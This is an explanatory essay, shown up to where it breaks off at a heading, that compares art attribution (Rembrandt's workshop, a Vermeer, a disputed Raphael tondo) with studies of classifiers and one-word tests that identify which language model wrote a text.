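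The team's members often agreed strongly, and they took this as a sign that they were right. Van de Wetering came to think that they had underestimated group pressure. The members also shared assumptions, so five votes for a verdict were much weaker evidence than five independent judgements.

### Pupils who painted like the master

Rembrandt had pupils in his workshop from 1628 to 1663. Most could already paint and came to him to learn his technique and style. They copied his pictures and made free variations on them, including variations on his self-portraits. Van de Wetering (2008), in *Connoisseurship and Rembrandt's Paintings*, calls such works "satellites" and thinks many of the 611 paintings that Bredius listed as Rembrandts in 1935 are satellites.

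A good pupil acquires his master's habits, so a picture that shows those habits may be the pupil's work. Even comparing how ears are painted, as Morelli did, may not help, since a pupil could watch Rembrandt paint an ear and have his own attempts corrected.

Rembrandt himself makes the test harder. Van de Wetering describes him as an artist without routine, for whom each work was a new experiment. If a connoisseur demands close agreement with the known works, some of Rembrandt's experiments will fail. If the connoisseur allows more variety, the best work of the pupils will pass. No setting of the standard avoids both errors, and the totals that scholars have reached suggest how widely their standards differed:

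| Catalogue | Year | Paintings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Valentiner | 1909, with a supplement in 1921 | 714 |
| Bredius | 1935 | 611 |
| Bauch | 1966 | 562 |
| Gerson | 1968 | 420 |
| Tümpel | 1986 | 285 |
| Slatkes | 1992 | 315 |
| Van de Wetering | 2014 | 348, by Schwartz's count |

The works accepted as genuine may also be misattributed. Most scholars once regarded the *Man with the Golden Helmet* in Berlin as one of Rembrandt's greatest paintings, but most now think he did not paint it. While they accepted it, they judged other pictures partly by the work of an unknown painter. An honest pupil's picture can distort the standard as van Meegeren's forgeries did, and it is harder to exclude because it contains no modern pigment or resin.

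### Van de Wetering's change of method

The disagreements ended the original team. In 1993 its four older members announced that they were withdrawing, partly because of their age and partly because van de Wetering's proposals had not convinced them. He continued with new colleagues and a different procedure.

He now asked first whether each picture could date from the seventeenth century, whether it could come from Rembrandt's workshop, and whether it was a copy or its maker had worked out the composition while painting. He then asked whether the maker was Rembrandt, a pupil or several people together, and he left arguments about style and quality until he had weighed the physical and historical evidence. He also dropped the A, B and C grades, partly because a single grade could not describe a picture that Rembrandt might have designed and a pupil painted.

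The *Girl in a Picture Frame* in Warsaw, signed and dated 1641, shows how materials and dates can be used to check an attribution. Two critics had connected it with Samuel van Hoogstraten, a pupil of Rembrandt who painted similar subjects. The picture is on poplar, which Dutch workshops hardly ever used, but so are its companion piece and six other Rembrandts from around 1640. Van Hoogstraten joined the workshop in 1642 at the earliest, a year after the date on the picture. He might have added a false date, but the companion piece is also dated 1641, and the signature on the *Girl* is not a much later addition.

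This makes van Hoogstraten very unlikely but does not exclude Ferdinand Bol, who was in the workshop until about 1641. To choose between Bol and Rembrandt, van de Wetering went back to what he saw in the picture. The swinging earring, the sleeve in motion and the fingers about to close on the frame show an interest in movement that he associates with Rembrandt in those years. The wood and the dates shortened the list of candidates, but the final choice still depended on connoisseurship.

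In *Rembrandt's Paintings Revisited*, the last volume of the catalogue, van de Wetering restored 70 paintings to Rembrandt. The project's first three volumes had rejected or strongly doubted 44 of them. Other scholars or museum curators had rejected the remaining 26, which date from after 1642. *Newly attributed Rembrandts*, a critic's blog post (Grumpy Art Historian, 2014), finds that van de Wetering had already accepted many of the 70 in the two previous volumes. The post counts 80 specially marked pictures, probably because it includes rediscovered works that the volume lists separately.

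In 1989 the team gave a C to a self-portrait signed and dated 1635, now at Buckland Abbey in Devon. The team thought the body clumsily structured, the area around the eyes weak and the X-ray untypical of Rembrandt, and suggested that someone in the workshop had painted the picture around 1638. When the owner died, her daughters could each keep one painting. Neither chose this one, which Sotheby's had valued at about £20,000, so it went to the National Trust, a British conservation charity, which had it examined and cleaned. Van de Wetering then accepted it as a Rembrandt, and its estimated value rose to £30 million.

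Schwartz complains that van de Wetering, who had co-written the 1989 verdict, never explained why the faults it described no longer counted against the attribution. This is a serious criticism, because if clumsy drawing was evidence against Rembrandt's authorship in 1989, it should still be, unless the team had misjudged the drawing or how often Rembrandt drew that way. Readers need to know which mistake the team made before they can judge its next verdict.

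Schwartz also doubts how much the project changed. It rejected some of the 101 paintings in the 1956 exhibition that had troubled Haak, but earlier scholars had already questioned all but nine of those. He calls the project "amplified connoisseurship" and disputes van de Wetering's description of the later method as Bayesian, meaning that it calculates how each piece of evidence changes the odds. Not all museums accepted the new verdicts. The Metropolitan Museum in New York owns *The Auctioneer*, one of the 70. Artnet News' *70 New Rembrandt Paintings Discovered* reports that the museum's curator Walter Liedtke told reporters he did not expect it to change its view that the picture is not by Rembrandt.

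### *A Young Woman Seated at the Virginals*

Studying a painting's materials can sometimes help more with attribution than it did for Rembrandt's workshop. One of the pictures de Vries rejected in 1948 was *A Young Woman Seated at the Virginals*, a canvas about 25 cm high of a woman at a small keyboard instrument, which he now believed an imitator had painted around 1800. *Young Woman Seated at a Virginal* (Liedtke and Wheelock, 2017) quotes a letter in which he later admitted that the van Meegeren affair had made him cautious and that he had rejected the picture without looking at it again. In 1957 he saw the painting after a partial cleaning and changed his mind, but he never published the correction, and other scholars went on repeating his doubts.

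In the mid-1990s its owner, Baron Rolin, commissioned a technical examination, and Sheldon and Costaras published the full results in *Johannes Vermeer's 'Young Woman Seated at a Virginal'* (2006). The first task was to date the picture. The yellow paint contains lead-tin yellow, a pigment that painters largely gave up in the eighteenth century and scientists rediscovered only in 1941. The picture was in a London collection by 1904, so van Meegeren, then a boy, could not have painted it. An imitator working around 1800 would have been very unlikely to use this yellow.

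The next question was who in the seventeenth century had made it. Several findings pointed to Vermeer:

| Feature | What the examination found | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, the preparatory layer under the paint | Two pale brown layers that match those of two late Vermeers in London in pigments, proportions and particle size | Strong, since other Delft painters' grounds did not match so closely |
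| Ultramarine, a very expensive blue | Particles mixed into the pale grey wall, where only a microscope reveals them | Strong, since Vermeer did this and most painters saved the pigment for important features |
| Green earth in the shadows of the skin | Present, as the green shadows of several late Vermeers suggest | Moderate, since few comparable paintings have been sampled |
| Vanishing point | A spot of paint where Vermeer usually stuck a pin to draw perspective lines with a chalked string | Supporting |
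| Canvas | The same thread count, irregularities and original size as *The Lacemaker*, an accepted Vermeer | Strong, especially after a later computer match |

The ultramarine in the wall is particularly useful for attribution because nobody can see it. A forger copying the look of a Vermeer wall would have had no reason to put the most expensive blue available into grey paint. Morelli hoped to use the way painters drew ears in a similar way, although imitators could see the ears.

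In 2010 a computer comparison of the weave indicated that the canvas came from the same bolt of cloth as that of *The Lacemaker*. The match makes it likely that both pieces of canvas were once in Vermeer's studio, but Delft painters may have shared a supplier, and someone else could have used a piece from the studio. *Counting Vermeer*, a study of his canvases by the Dutch art-history institute RKD, therefore slightly overstates the evidence when it treats the match as proof of the attribution. The case for the attribution rests on the canvas, the ground and the pigments together.

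Sheldon and Costaras conclude that if Vermeer did not paint the picture, the painter must have known his materials, practice and personal style intimately, and that no such painter is known. The same argument would fail for Rembrandt, because many such painters are known. Even for Vermeer, the absence of a known pupil is weaker evidence than it would be for a painter with a well-documented workshop, because, as Sheldon and Costaras note, almost nothing is known about how his studio worked.

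The woman's yellow shawl is cruder than the rest of the picture and covers an earlier, more delicate bodice. Sheldon and Costaras found no dirt or varnish between the two layers, which suggested that the shawl was painted soon after the bodice. Later researchers found particles of feldspar there, probably dust from Delft's potteries, which suggests that the picture stood in the studio for some time before the shawl was added. Arthur Wheelock, who advises the collection that owns the picture, once thought that another painter added the shawl after Vermeer's death. He now believes that Vermeer added it himself in 1675, as The Art Newspaper's *Conservation on mysterious Vermeer painting reveals it may have been his final* (2025) reports. The Rijksmuseum also attributes the shawl to Vermeer, but dates it to the original work on the picture in the early 1670s. The dust helps date the shawl, but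 the argument about who painted it still depends on comparing folds of cloth.

### Two computer verdicts on one Madonna

In 2023 computer analysis led to a similar dispute about Raphael. The de Brécy Tondo is a round painting of the Virgin and Child that the English businessman George Lester Winward bought in 1981. Its figures closely resemble those in Raphael's *Sistine Madonna* of about 1513, and many people had taken it for a Victorian copy. Researchers at the universities of Bradford and Nottingham used facial-recognition software to compare the faces in the two paintings. The University of Bradford announced in *Mystery portrait is “undoubtedly” Raphael masterpiece, according to new scientific analysis* that the faces were identical.

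Art Recognition, a company that uses AI to assess who painted a picture, then ran its own system on the Tondo and found an 85% probability that Raphael did not paint it. Art Recognition's *Raphael* contrasts this result with Bradford's earlier report of a 95% resemblance between the pictures.

The two percentages measure different things, and both could be correct. Bradford's figure describes how alike the faces are. A careful copy of the *Sistine Madonna* would also have very similar faces, since a copyist would take the most trouble over them. The resemblance is therefore good evidence that whoever painted the Tondo knew Raphael's design, but it hardly helps to decide between Raphael and a copyist. Art Recognition's figure concerns authorship, but its reliability depends on how often the system is right about pictures of this kind, especially good copies.

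Harris (2023), in *‘Clearly a copy from the 19th century’*, reported that specialists in Old Master paintings rejected the attribution. Some of their objections concerned features that a comparison of faces leaves out. According to Rehs Galleries (2023), the Raphael scholar Jürg Meyer zur Capellen pointed to the priming, the layer that prepares a canvas for paint. It completely hides the weave in the Tondo, whereas the texture still shows through in Raphael's paintings on canvas. He also found an odd green in the shading of the figures, unlike the warm colours of the *Sistine Madonna*.

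## Classifiers trained to tell models apart

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. Researchers who study language models can generate thousands of texts for this purpose, know for certain which model wrote each one, and hold some back as a test. Art historians had no such supply, since Bredius could not ask Vermeer for another painting and the Rembrandt team had to argue over which pictures were securely attributed before comparing anything with them.

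### Five chatbots of 2024

Sun and colleagues presented such an experiment in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They tested five chatbots: GPT-4o (the model then behind ChatGPT), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. All five answered prompts from the same public collection, so a classifier could not identify the source by differences in topic. Each chatbot contributed 10,000 responses for training and 1,000 for testing.

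The classifier started as an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The researchers added a final layer that gives each of the five chatbots a score, then fine-tuned (further trained) the model on the labelled responses using LoRA, a technique that leaves the original model unchanged and learns a small set of corrections to add to it. The classifier used only the first 512 tokens of each response. On the test responses, it identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When choosing between two chatbots, its accuracy ranged from 97.2% for ChatGPT versus DeepSeek to 99.9% for Gemini versus DeepSeek.

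BERT, a much older embedding model from 2018, still reached 91.1%, so the result does not depend on using one particularly strong model. The source of the prompts also made little difference. In a separate test with four smaller open models, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on responses to one collection of prompts and tested it on responses to another. Accuracy was between 88.3% and 99.1%, depending on the collections.

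The settings that control a model's random draws leave only a faint mark of their own. A classifier trained to tell apart two sampling methods used with the same Llama model was right at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing these settings therefore does little to disguise the model.

### How word counts add up

A fine-tuned embedding model gives no reasons for its answers. Sun and colleagues therefore also built a simpler classifier whose reasons anyone can read. It counts the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a response and gives more weight to the rare ones. In the textbook version of this method, known as TF-IDF, the value of a phrase in a response is:

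value = number of times the phrase occurs × log(number of all responses / number of responses that contain it)

A phrase found in half of all responses has a rarity factor of about 0.7, and one found in one response in a hundred has a factor of 4.6. During training, the classifier learns a positive or negative weight for each phrase for each chatbot. To classify a new response, it multiplies each phrase's value by its weight for a given chatbot, adds up the products, and selects the chatbot with the highest total. This method was right 85.5% of the time.

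The phrases with the largest weights are ordinary. Sun and colleagues list "such as", "overall" and "utilize" for ChatGPT, "according to" and "based on" for Claude, and "below is" and "in summary" for DeepSeek. Gemini's list includes "essentially", which the model often puts before a conclusion, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI Chatbots have telltale quirks. Researchers can spot them with 97% accuracy*. Grok's list includes "remember", because the model often reminds users of key points. "Certainly" is on both ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's lists.

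Suppose one of three chatbots wrote the response "Certainly! Based on the text, the museum owns various works, such as prints and maps". The phrases below are from the real lists, but the numbers are invented. Each number is a phrase's value multiplied by its weight.

| Phrase | ChatGPT | Claude | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| certainly | 1.2 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| based on | −0.3 | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| the text | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
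| various | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| such as | 1.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Total | 2.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The classifier turns the totals into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each total and dividing each result by the sum of all three. ChatGPT gets 76%, DeepSeek 15% and Claude 8%. The opening word slightly favoured DeepSeek and the next phrase favoured Claude, but "various" and "such as" outweighed them. If the response had said only that the museum "owns works", Claude and DeepSeek would have tied at 38% each, with ChatGPT last at 23%. The classifier can easily attribute a short response to the wrong chatbot in this way.

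The difference between two models' totals works like the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Here ChatGPT's total is 1.6 higher than DeepSeek's, which makes ChatGPT about five times as probable. Because the classifier learns all its weights at once, it is also less likely to count related tells twice. For example, "based on" and "the text" often occur together, and the classifier can divide the weight between them.

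### Which parts of a response identify the model

To find out which features of a response identify its source model, Sun and colleagues altered the responses in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version. They used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, for the rewriting.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full response | 97.1% |
| The words, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
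| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with a marker in place of the text | 73.1% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |
| A paraphrase | 91.4% |
| A translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
| The first token only | About 50% |

Most of the information is in the choice of words. The classifier still gets almost nine responses in ten right after the words are shuffled. Some of the differences are in very common words. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four chatbots. Such words meet Berenson's tests for a useful detail very well, since they express little and attract no attention. Individual letters are even more trivial, but all five chatbots use them at almost the same rates, and shuffling the letters removes most of the evidence.

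Formatting and opening words also helped classifiers tell the models apart. ChatGPT often used headings and put its key points in bold, while many of Claude's responses had neither. The first token is informative because chatbots have stock openings, such as ChatGPT's "Certainly" and Claude's "According to the text". Classifiers could still identify the four open models when the researchers asked for plain text without lists or bold type, with accuracy falling only from 96.3% to 91.4%. Limiting responses to 100 words instead reduced it to 93.0%.

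The results for rewritten text are harder to interpret. Chinese translations contain almost none of the original words, yet a classifier identified the source of 91.8% of them, so Sun and colleagues conclude that the chatbots also differ in what they say. That is probably true, but the evidence is weaker than the figure suggests. The instructions were only to translate or paraphrase the text, so headings, lists and the length of each part may have survived, and a classifier can reach 73.1% accuracy from formatting alone. The summaries are better evidence because each was a single paragraph, so a classifier that still identifies 58.1% of them must be using something closer to content, such as which points a chatbot makes.

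The classifiers were also trained on thousands of rewritten responses from each chatbot. Someone checking a disguised essay usually has no such collection and doesn't know which program did the rewriting. The 91.4% for paraphrases is therefore a poor guide to how well attribution works when a student paraphrases an essay to hide its source.

These results support only half of Morelli's idea. Small habits can identify a chatbot, but so can its openings, layout and choice of points, which make up much of the general impression he distrusted. Morelli preferred earlobes because copyists reproduce the striking features first. Nobody had asked these chatbots to imitate one another, so their striking features were as reliable as their minor ones. His reasoning applies better to disguised text, because people hiding their use of ChatGPT would delete "Certainly!" and the bold type long before changing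 how often they used "the".

### Close relatives and missing candidates

Models from the same lab are harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on four sizes of Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It was right 59.8% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. Between pairs of sizes, accuracy ranged from 63.1% for the 14 and 32 billion versions to 85.5% for the 14 and 72 billion versions. Models that differ only in size evidently still write differently, but much less so than models from different labs.

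In another test, Sun and colleagues added Phi-4, a Microsoft model, to the five chatbots. They then left one of the six out of training and had the classifier assign the missing model's responses to the other five. It assigned 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT and 76.0% of DeepSeek's to Phi-4. The researchers treat these percentages as a measure of how similar the models are, but the figures also show that attribution errors can be concentrated on one model. An investigator with a hundred texts from an unlisted model could find that the classifier assigned more than eighty to the same wrong chatbot, and might mistake that agreement for confirmation.

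### The same method on newer models

The five chatbots are now obsolete, and so are the classifiers that learned to recognise them. The method is not. Ko and colleagues also trained Sun's classifier on the older versions in their test of five recent model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama), with about 30,000 texts per family. They then tried it on four sets of texts:

| Test texts | Sun's classifier |
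|---|---|
| Familiar versions, familiar kinds of text | 99.6% |
| Familiar versions, new kinds of text | 95.0% |
| Newer versions, familiar kinds of text | 72.0% |
| Newer versions, new kinds of text | 65.3% |

The new kinds of text were patents and answers for Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer website, all written by the models under an assigned persona. Ko and colleagues' own method reached 74.3% on the hardest set, so a better design recovers part of the loss. Both methods did worse with a new version of the model than with a new kind of text.

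Modarres and colleagues (October 2026) studied how much evidence of a text's source model remains as the obvious cues disappear. They had eight models, one per family, each answer 799 prompts: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. The researchers measured four groups of features in every answer: layout, grammar and vocabulary statistics, the words and letter sequences themselves, and an embedding intended to capture meaning. A linear classifier trained on all four groups identified the source model 81.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

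That is well below 97.1%, but it does not show that models have become more alike. The classifier had more models to choose from and learned from about 640 answers per model, compared with 10,000 for Sun's. It also used fixed measurements, whereas a fine-tuned embedding model can adapt to the task. The fairer comparison is with Sun's word-count method, which scored 85.5% on five chatbots. Ko and colleagues scored 99.6% on familiar texts, which is further evidence that newer families are still easy to separate when training data is plentiful.

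The main value of the experiment is in the removals:

| Version of the answer | All features | Words and letter sequences | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 81.4% | 80.1% | 52.4% |
| Opening and closing words cut | 76.1% | 76.3% | 48.8% |
| Formatting also removed | 71.9% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| Capitals, punctuation and symbols also removed | 67.0% | 67.8% | 25.6% |
| Paraphrased | 71.9% | 68.2% | 48.1% |
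| Paraphrased, then all the same cuts | 55.9% | 53.9% | 23.1% |

Cutting up to 15 words from each end lowers accuracy by only about five points, so stock openings are quick evidence but seldom the only evidence. The paraphrased answers resolve some of the doubt about Sun's rewritten responses. GPT-4o mini paraphrased these too, with instructions to keep the broad arrangement of paragraphs and lists, and accuracy using the layout features fell by only about four points. When the researchers also removed the layout, total accuracy fell from 71.9% to 55.9%. Much of the evidence that survives paraphrasing is therefore in the layout. Even with the wording changed and every comma removed, 55.9% is more than four times the rate for guessing.

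A further test shows how much knowing the prompt helps. Answers to the same question have a lot in common, whichever models wrote them. Modarres and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all eight models' answers to a prompt and subtracted that average from each answer's embedding, leaving only how each answer differed from the rest. Accuracy based on the embeddings alone rose from 66.0% to 83.8%. However, the calculation needs an answer from every candidate model to the same prompt, and someone who finds an unlabelled text rarely knows the prompt.

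### Siblings and light adaptations

Modarres and colleagues also tested pairs of models from the same family, where guessing gives 50%. For the six possible pairs of four Llama models, accuracy was between 61% and 72%. Other families varied far more:

| Pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 61.4% |
| Qwen3 8B and 14B | 62.3% |
| Two releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | 70.5% |
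| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 79.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.9% |
| Mistral Small (January 2025) and Small 3.2 | 94.4% |

The two Mistral models have the same name and size, yet they are the easiest pair to tell apart, presumably because the company changed their training. A family name is therefore an unreliable guide to how similar two models are. Still, most pairs within a family are much harder to separate than models from different labs. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found the same gap with a linear classifier on embeddings, which identified the family with 80.4% accuracy and the individual model with 49.6%.

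The most fine-grained comparison was between versions of the same model. Modarres and colleagues used LoRA, the technique behind Sun's classifier, to briefly train a Llama and a Qwen model, each with 8 billion parameters, on 1,200 mathematics problems. They varied the strength of LoRA's corrections from 5% to 100%, producing seven versions of each model. These versions answered the same general prompts as before.

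Averaged over all strengths, classifiers using any one group of features told the adapted Llama from the original with 58 to 60% accuracy, and the adapted Qwen from the original with 68 to 70%. A little training on mathematics had therefore changed how the models wrote about other things. Accuracy in telling one strength from the next was only 51 to 53% for Llama and 55 to 57% for Qwen. Companies often adapt open models in this way for their own products. A single answer from such a product can be weak evidence that its model differs from the original, but it is almost no evidence of which of two similar adaptations produced it.

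### New prompts and other languages

The 799 prompts came from four sets. When Modarres and colleagues trained on three sets and tested on the fourth, average accuracy fell from 81.4% to 75.5%. That average is somewhat inflated because two of the sets are samples from one collection, so the classifier trained on one when it was tested on the other. Accuracy on those two sets was 84.2% and 81.4%. The remaining two sets scored 68.6% and 67.9%, which are better estimates of how the classifier would do on unfamiliar kinds of requests.

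One of those two sets included tasks that leave a model little freedom. Texts that combined four supplied notes were almost as hard to attribute as rewritten passages, with an accuracy of 39%. But average accuracy can hide large differences between models. The classifier recognised all of Claude Haiku 4.5's combined texts and 75% of its rewritten passages. For GPT-4.1, it recognised only 15% and 12.5%, no better than guessing.

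The researchers then translated the prompts into Persian and Mandarin Chinese and collected new answers. Classifiers trained and tested in the same language were 86.4% accurate for Persian and 83.6% for Chinese, slightly higher than for English. Accuracy was much lower when the training and test languages differed, ranging from 19.7% (trained on Persian, tested on English) to 39.0% (trained on English, tested on Chinese). For these cross-language tests, the researchers had to leave out the word features, since a list of English words is no use for Persian text. Models evidently have recognisable habits in every language tested, but a classifier has to learn most of them again for each language.

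### Idiolects and a change of generation

Linguists call one person's way of using a language an *idiolect*. Karolina Rudnicka, a linguist at the University of Gdańsk, has asked whether the term fits language models. In Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, she describes applying Burrows's Delta, a standard measure in stylometry (the statistical study of writing style), to texts about diabetes. The measure compares how often texts use common words, and a smaller distance suggests the same author. A sample of ChatGPT's texts had a distance of 0.92 from all of ChatGPT's texts and 1.49 from Gemini's. A sample of Gemini's texts had a distance of 0.84 from Gemini's and 1.45 from ChatGPT's. Each sample came from the collection it matched, so the match looks closer than it would with new texts. The two models' vocabulary still differed clearly, with ChatGPT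 writing "glucose" more than twice as often as "sugar" and Gemini doing the reverse.

In a later, larger study, *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) compared twelve models, six from a 2024 collection and six that they ran in 2026 on the same prompts. As a check, they also ran an older model, Mistral 7B, twice more. For texts on health misinformation, they measured how often the 150 most frequent words appeared in samples of 10,000 words, then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the samples differ most. The two new runs of Mistral 7B were in almost the same place, so a model's profile is stable when the model doesn't change.

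The main stylistic difference was between years rather than labs. All six models in the 2024 group fell on one side, with abstract nouns and formal phrasing. Five of the six in the 2026 group fell on the other, with more direct and argumentative prose. The exception, Mistral Nemo, dates from mid-2024. A modern-sounding text may therefore be better evidence of its source model's period than of its family.

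Models of the same generation still had different habits. Rudnicka and Juzek counted contractions such as "don't" and "it's", which Claude Haiku 4.5 used 30,612 times per million words and GPT-5.4 Mini 1,236 times. Gemini 3 Flash used almost as few, at 1,564, but 87% of them were negations like "don't", whereas most models favour forms like "it's". The older Claude Haiku in the study used 2,550 per million, a twelfth of its successor's rate. Frequent contractions are therefore good evidence that a text came from Claude Haiku 4.5 rather than another model in the study, but they would be a misleading test for Claude models in general. Rudnicka and Juzek do not report how accurately a single text can be matched to its model, and their 10,000-word samples are far longer than most essays.

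### Naming a model from the structure of a post

All of these methods use wording at some point. In *SlopShape*, Madler (2026), who works at a company called Sitefire, tried to identify models without it. Madler took 2,250 company blog posts from before the release of ChatGPT, reconstructed a brief from each, and had five models write their own versions from the brief. A language model then answered 176 fixed questions about the structure of every post, such as whether it states its thesis before the first section or contrasts an outdated way of working with a modern one. A classifier used only these answers to attribute each post to one of the five models or to a human author.

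The classifier was right 68.6% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Much of that success came from the human posts, which scored 0.94 on a combined measure of missed and mistaken attributions, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 scored 0.79, and the other four models scored between 0.54 and 0.62. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest to identify. Madler found 17 structural features that chiefly marked human posts, but none that chiefly marked Claude's. The models mostly share one structure, stating a post's plan and restating its thesis at the end, so structure is better evidence that an AI wrote a post than of which AI wrote it.

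The ranking also depends on the kind of text. Madler copied the design from StoryScope, a study of fiction by the same five models, in which Claude was the easiest to identify. A tell learned from stories may not work on company blogs. Madler also had each model reword its own posts and found that the classifier could still separate AI from human posts almost as well as before. Madler did not test whether it could still name the model behind a reworded post, so the 68.6% applies only to the original posts.

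### How well people do

People are far worse than classifiers at telling models apart. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*, Sun and the other researchers were right only 60 to 70% of the time when they tried to distinguish two models themselves. Guessing would have given 50%, and their classifier exceeded 97% on every pair of the five chatbots. The researchers studied the models professionally, but the account does not include how many texts they judged or how long they had practised.

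Untrained readers struggle even to tell whether a machine wrote a text, which is easier than identifying the model. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably distinguish the work of six language models from human writing. Participants who reported expertise in the subject did better, and accuracy declined after about 30 texts as people grew tired. A classifier has an advantage partly because it does not tire and can weigh thousands of small differences in every text, such as how often "the" appears.

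## Models asked for a single word

A one-word answer is about the smallest output that can show a model's habits. "Name a tree" has hundreds of correct answers, so a model that keeps naming the same tree does so from habit. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent 96 such requests to 105 models from more than twenty labs. Parikh sent each model each request eight times, in separate conversations, and scored the answers by exact match.

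Most models gave the same answers. Oak made up 95% of the answers for a tree, and in 28 of the 96 categories a single answer made up at least 80%. When models were asked simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

People's answers vary more than the models'. In surveys of American students from around 2004, only 31% named oak first. The models' top answer had a larger share than the students' top answer in 18 of the 20 categories that both the census and the surveys covered. The comparison is rough, because the students listed as many examples as they could and Parikh used only the first one each student listed.

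Avoiding the most common answer seldom makes a model distinctive, because models usually share a second choice too. When models named an inventor other than Edison, 95% of the answers were Tesla, and when they named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. Even when Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian.

### Scoring an unusual answer

Parikh measures how unusual an answer is by its surprisal, in bits:

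surprisal = −log₂((n + 1) / (N + V))

Here n is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the number of answers they gave in the category, and V is the number of different answers in the category, including those of the model being scored. Adding 1 to n keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer. Each extra bit means the answer is half as probable.

If the other 104 models give 832 answers when asked for a tree, 790 of them are oak, and 20 different trees occur, then oak has a probability of 791/852, or 0.93, and scores about 0.1 bits. A tree that no other model named has a probability of 1/852 and scores about 9.7 bits. A model that answers oak seven times and that other tree once averages 1.3 bits per answer.

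Averaged over all categories, the scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. A model can score high because it consistently gives unusual answers or because its answers vary widely. To separate the two, Parikh repeated the census at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most probable token. WizardLM-2, which had a high score, fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, so most of its originality came from random sampling. But only 58 of the 105 connections applied the temperature setting, and none of the connections to Claude models did.

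Claude Fable 5 scores a moderate 1.76, but its answers are very consistent. It named gouda in all eight runs that asked for a cheese and mango in all eight that asked for a fruit. Mango alone is weak evidence that Claude Fable 5 is the source, since it makes up 77% of all fruit answers other than apple.

Related models share some of their rare answers, but this only becomes clear when many models are compared. Parikh tested all 5,460 pairs for shared rare answers, allowing for how often each model avoids the top answer and how obscure its alternatives are. No pair shared more than chance would explain, but two models have too few rare answers in common over 96 categories for such a test to detect much. When Parikh pooled the pairs by family, the resemblance was clear. The nearest neighbour of 56 out of 93 models was from the same family, compared with 43 expected by chance. The pairwise test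 measured only resemblance, so its result does not mean that two models are impossible to tell apart.

### Comparing the whole spread of answers

Surprisal reduces a model to one number, and two models with the same number may give quite different answers. Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough*, from July 2026, uses the full distribution of answers. It includes ten tasks, such as picking a random number, naming a colour and flipping a coin, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Bruckner ran each of the 40 task-language combinations on 165 models, usually 30 times per model. Collecting the data cost $34.44.

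The raw answers differ between models. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100 in English, Qwen3-Max gave 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly gave 47, and Llama 3.3 mostly gave 53. GPT-4o varied between 37, 42 and 57.

Bruckner compares two models with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which uses entropy (H), a measure of how spread out a set of answers is:

H = −(the sum, over all answers, of p × log₂ p), where p is an answer's share

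distance = H of the two models' averaged shares − the average of their separate H values

The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the models have no answer in common. Suppose model A always answers 42, while B answers 42 half the time and 37 the other half. Their entropies are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. Their averaged shares are 75% for 42 and 25% for 37, which have an entropy of 0.81. The distance is the difference between 0.81 and 0.5, or 0.31. For a single combination, the median distance was 0.075 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.489 between different models.

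Bruckner then assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour, which was correct for 59.5% of 163 models, compared with 18.4% by chance. The method correctly placed 90% of the GPT models but only 58% of the Claude and Llama models. The overall figure includes 17 models from unrelated companies labelled "other", which the method could hardly be expected to group together. Heavy post-training can erase the family resemblance. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models is built on Llama 3.3, yet its answers are closer to Qwen's than to those of any Llama model.

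Checking one claimed identity is easier. The tester collects answers from a trusted copy of the model, compares them with answers from the suspect connection, and accepts the claim if the distance is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold rejects more genuine copies but accepts fewer impostors. When the threshold was set so that the two error rates were equal, each was 7.3%. The rate rose to 10.6% with only eight of the 40 combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, and to 23.3% with one combination.

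If 100 out of 1,000 connections serve a substitute model, a test with the 7.3% error rate catches about 93 of them. It also flags about 66 of the connections that serve the genuine model, so roughly four in ten flags are false. Bruckner drew the impostors from all the other models, and a model closely related to the genuine one would be harder to catch than the average impostor.

The same model can also behave differently depending on which company serves it. Of 34 pairs of providers serving the same model, ten differed more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Some of those providers may have compressed the model to run it more cheaply, and others may have been running an updated version.

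### Naming the exact model from forty answers

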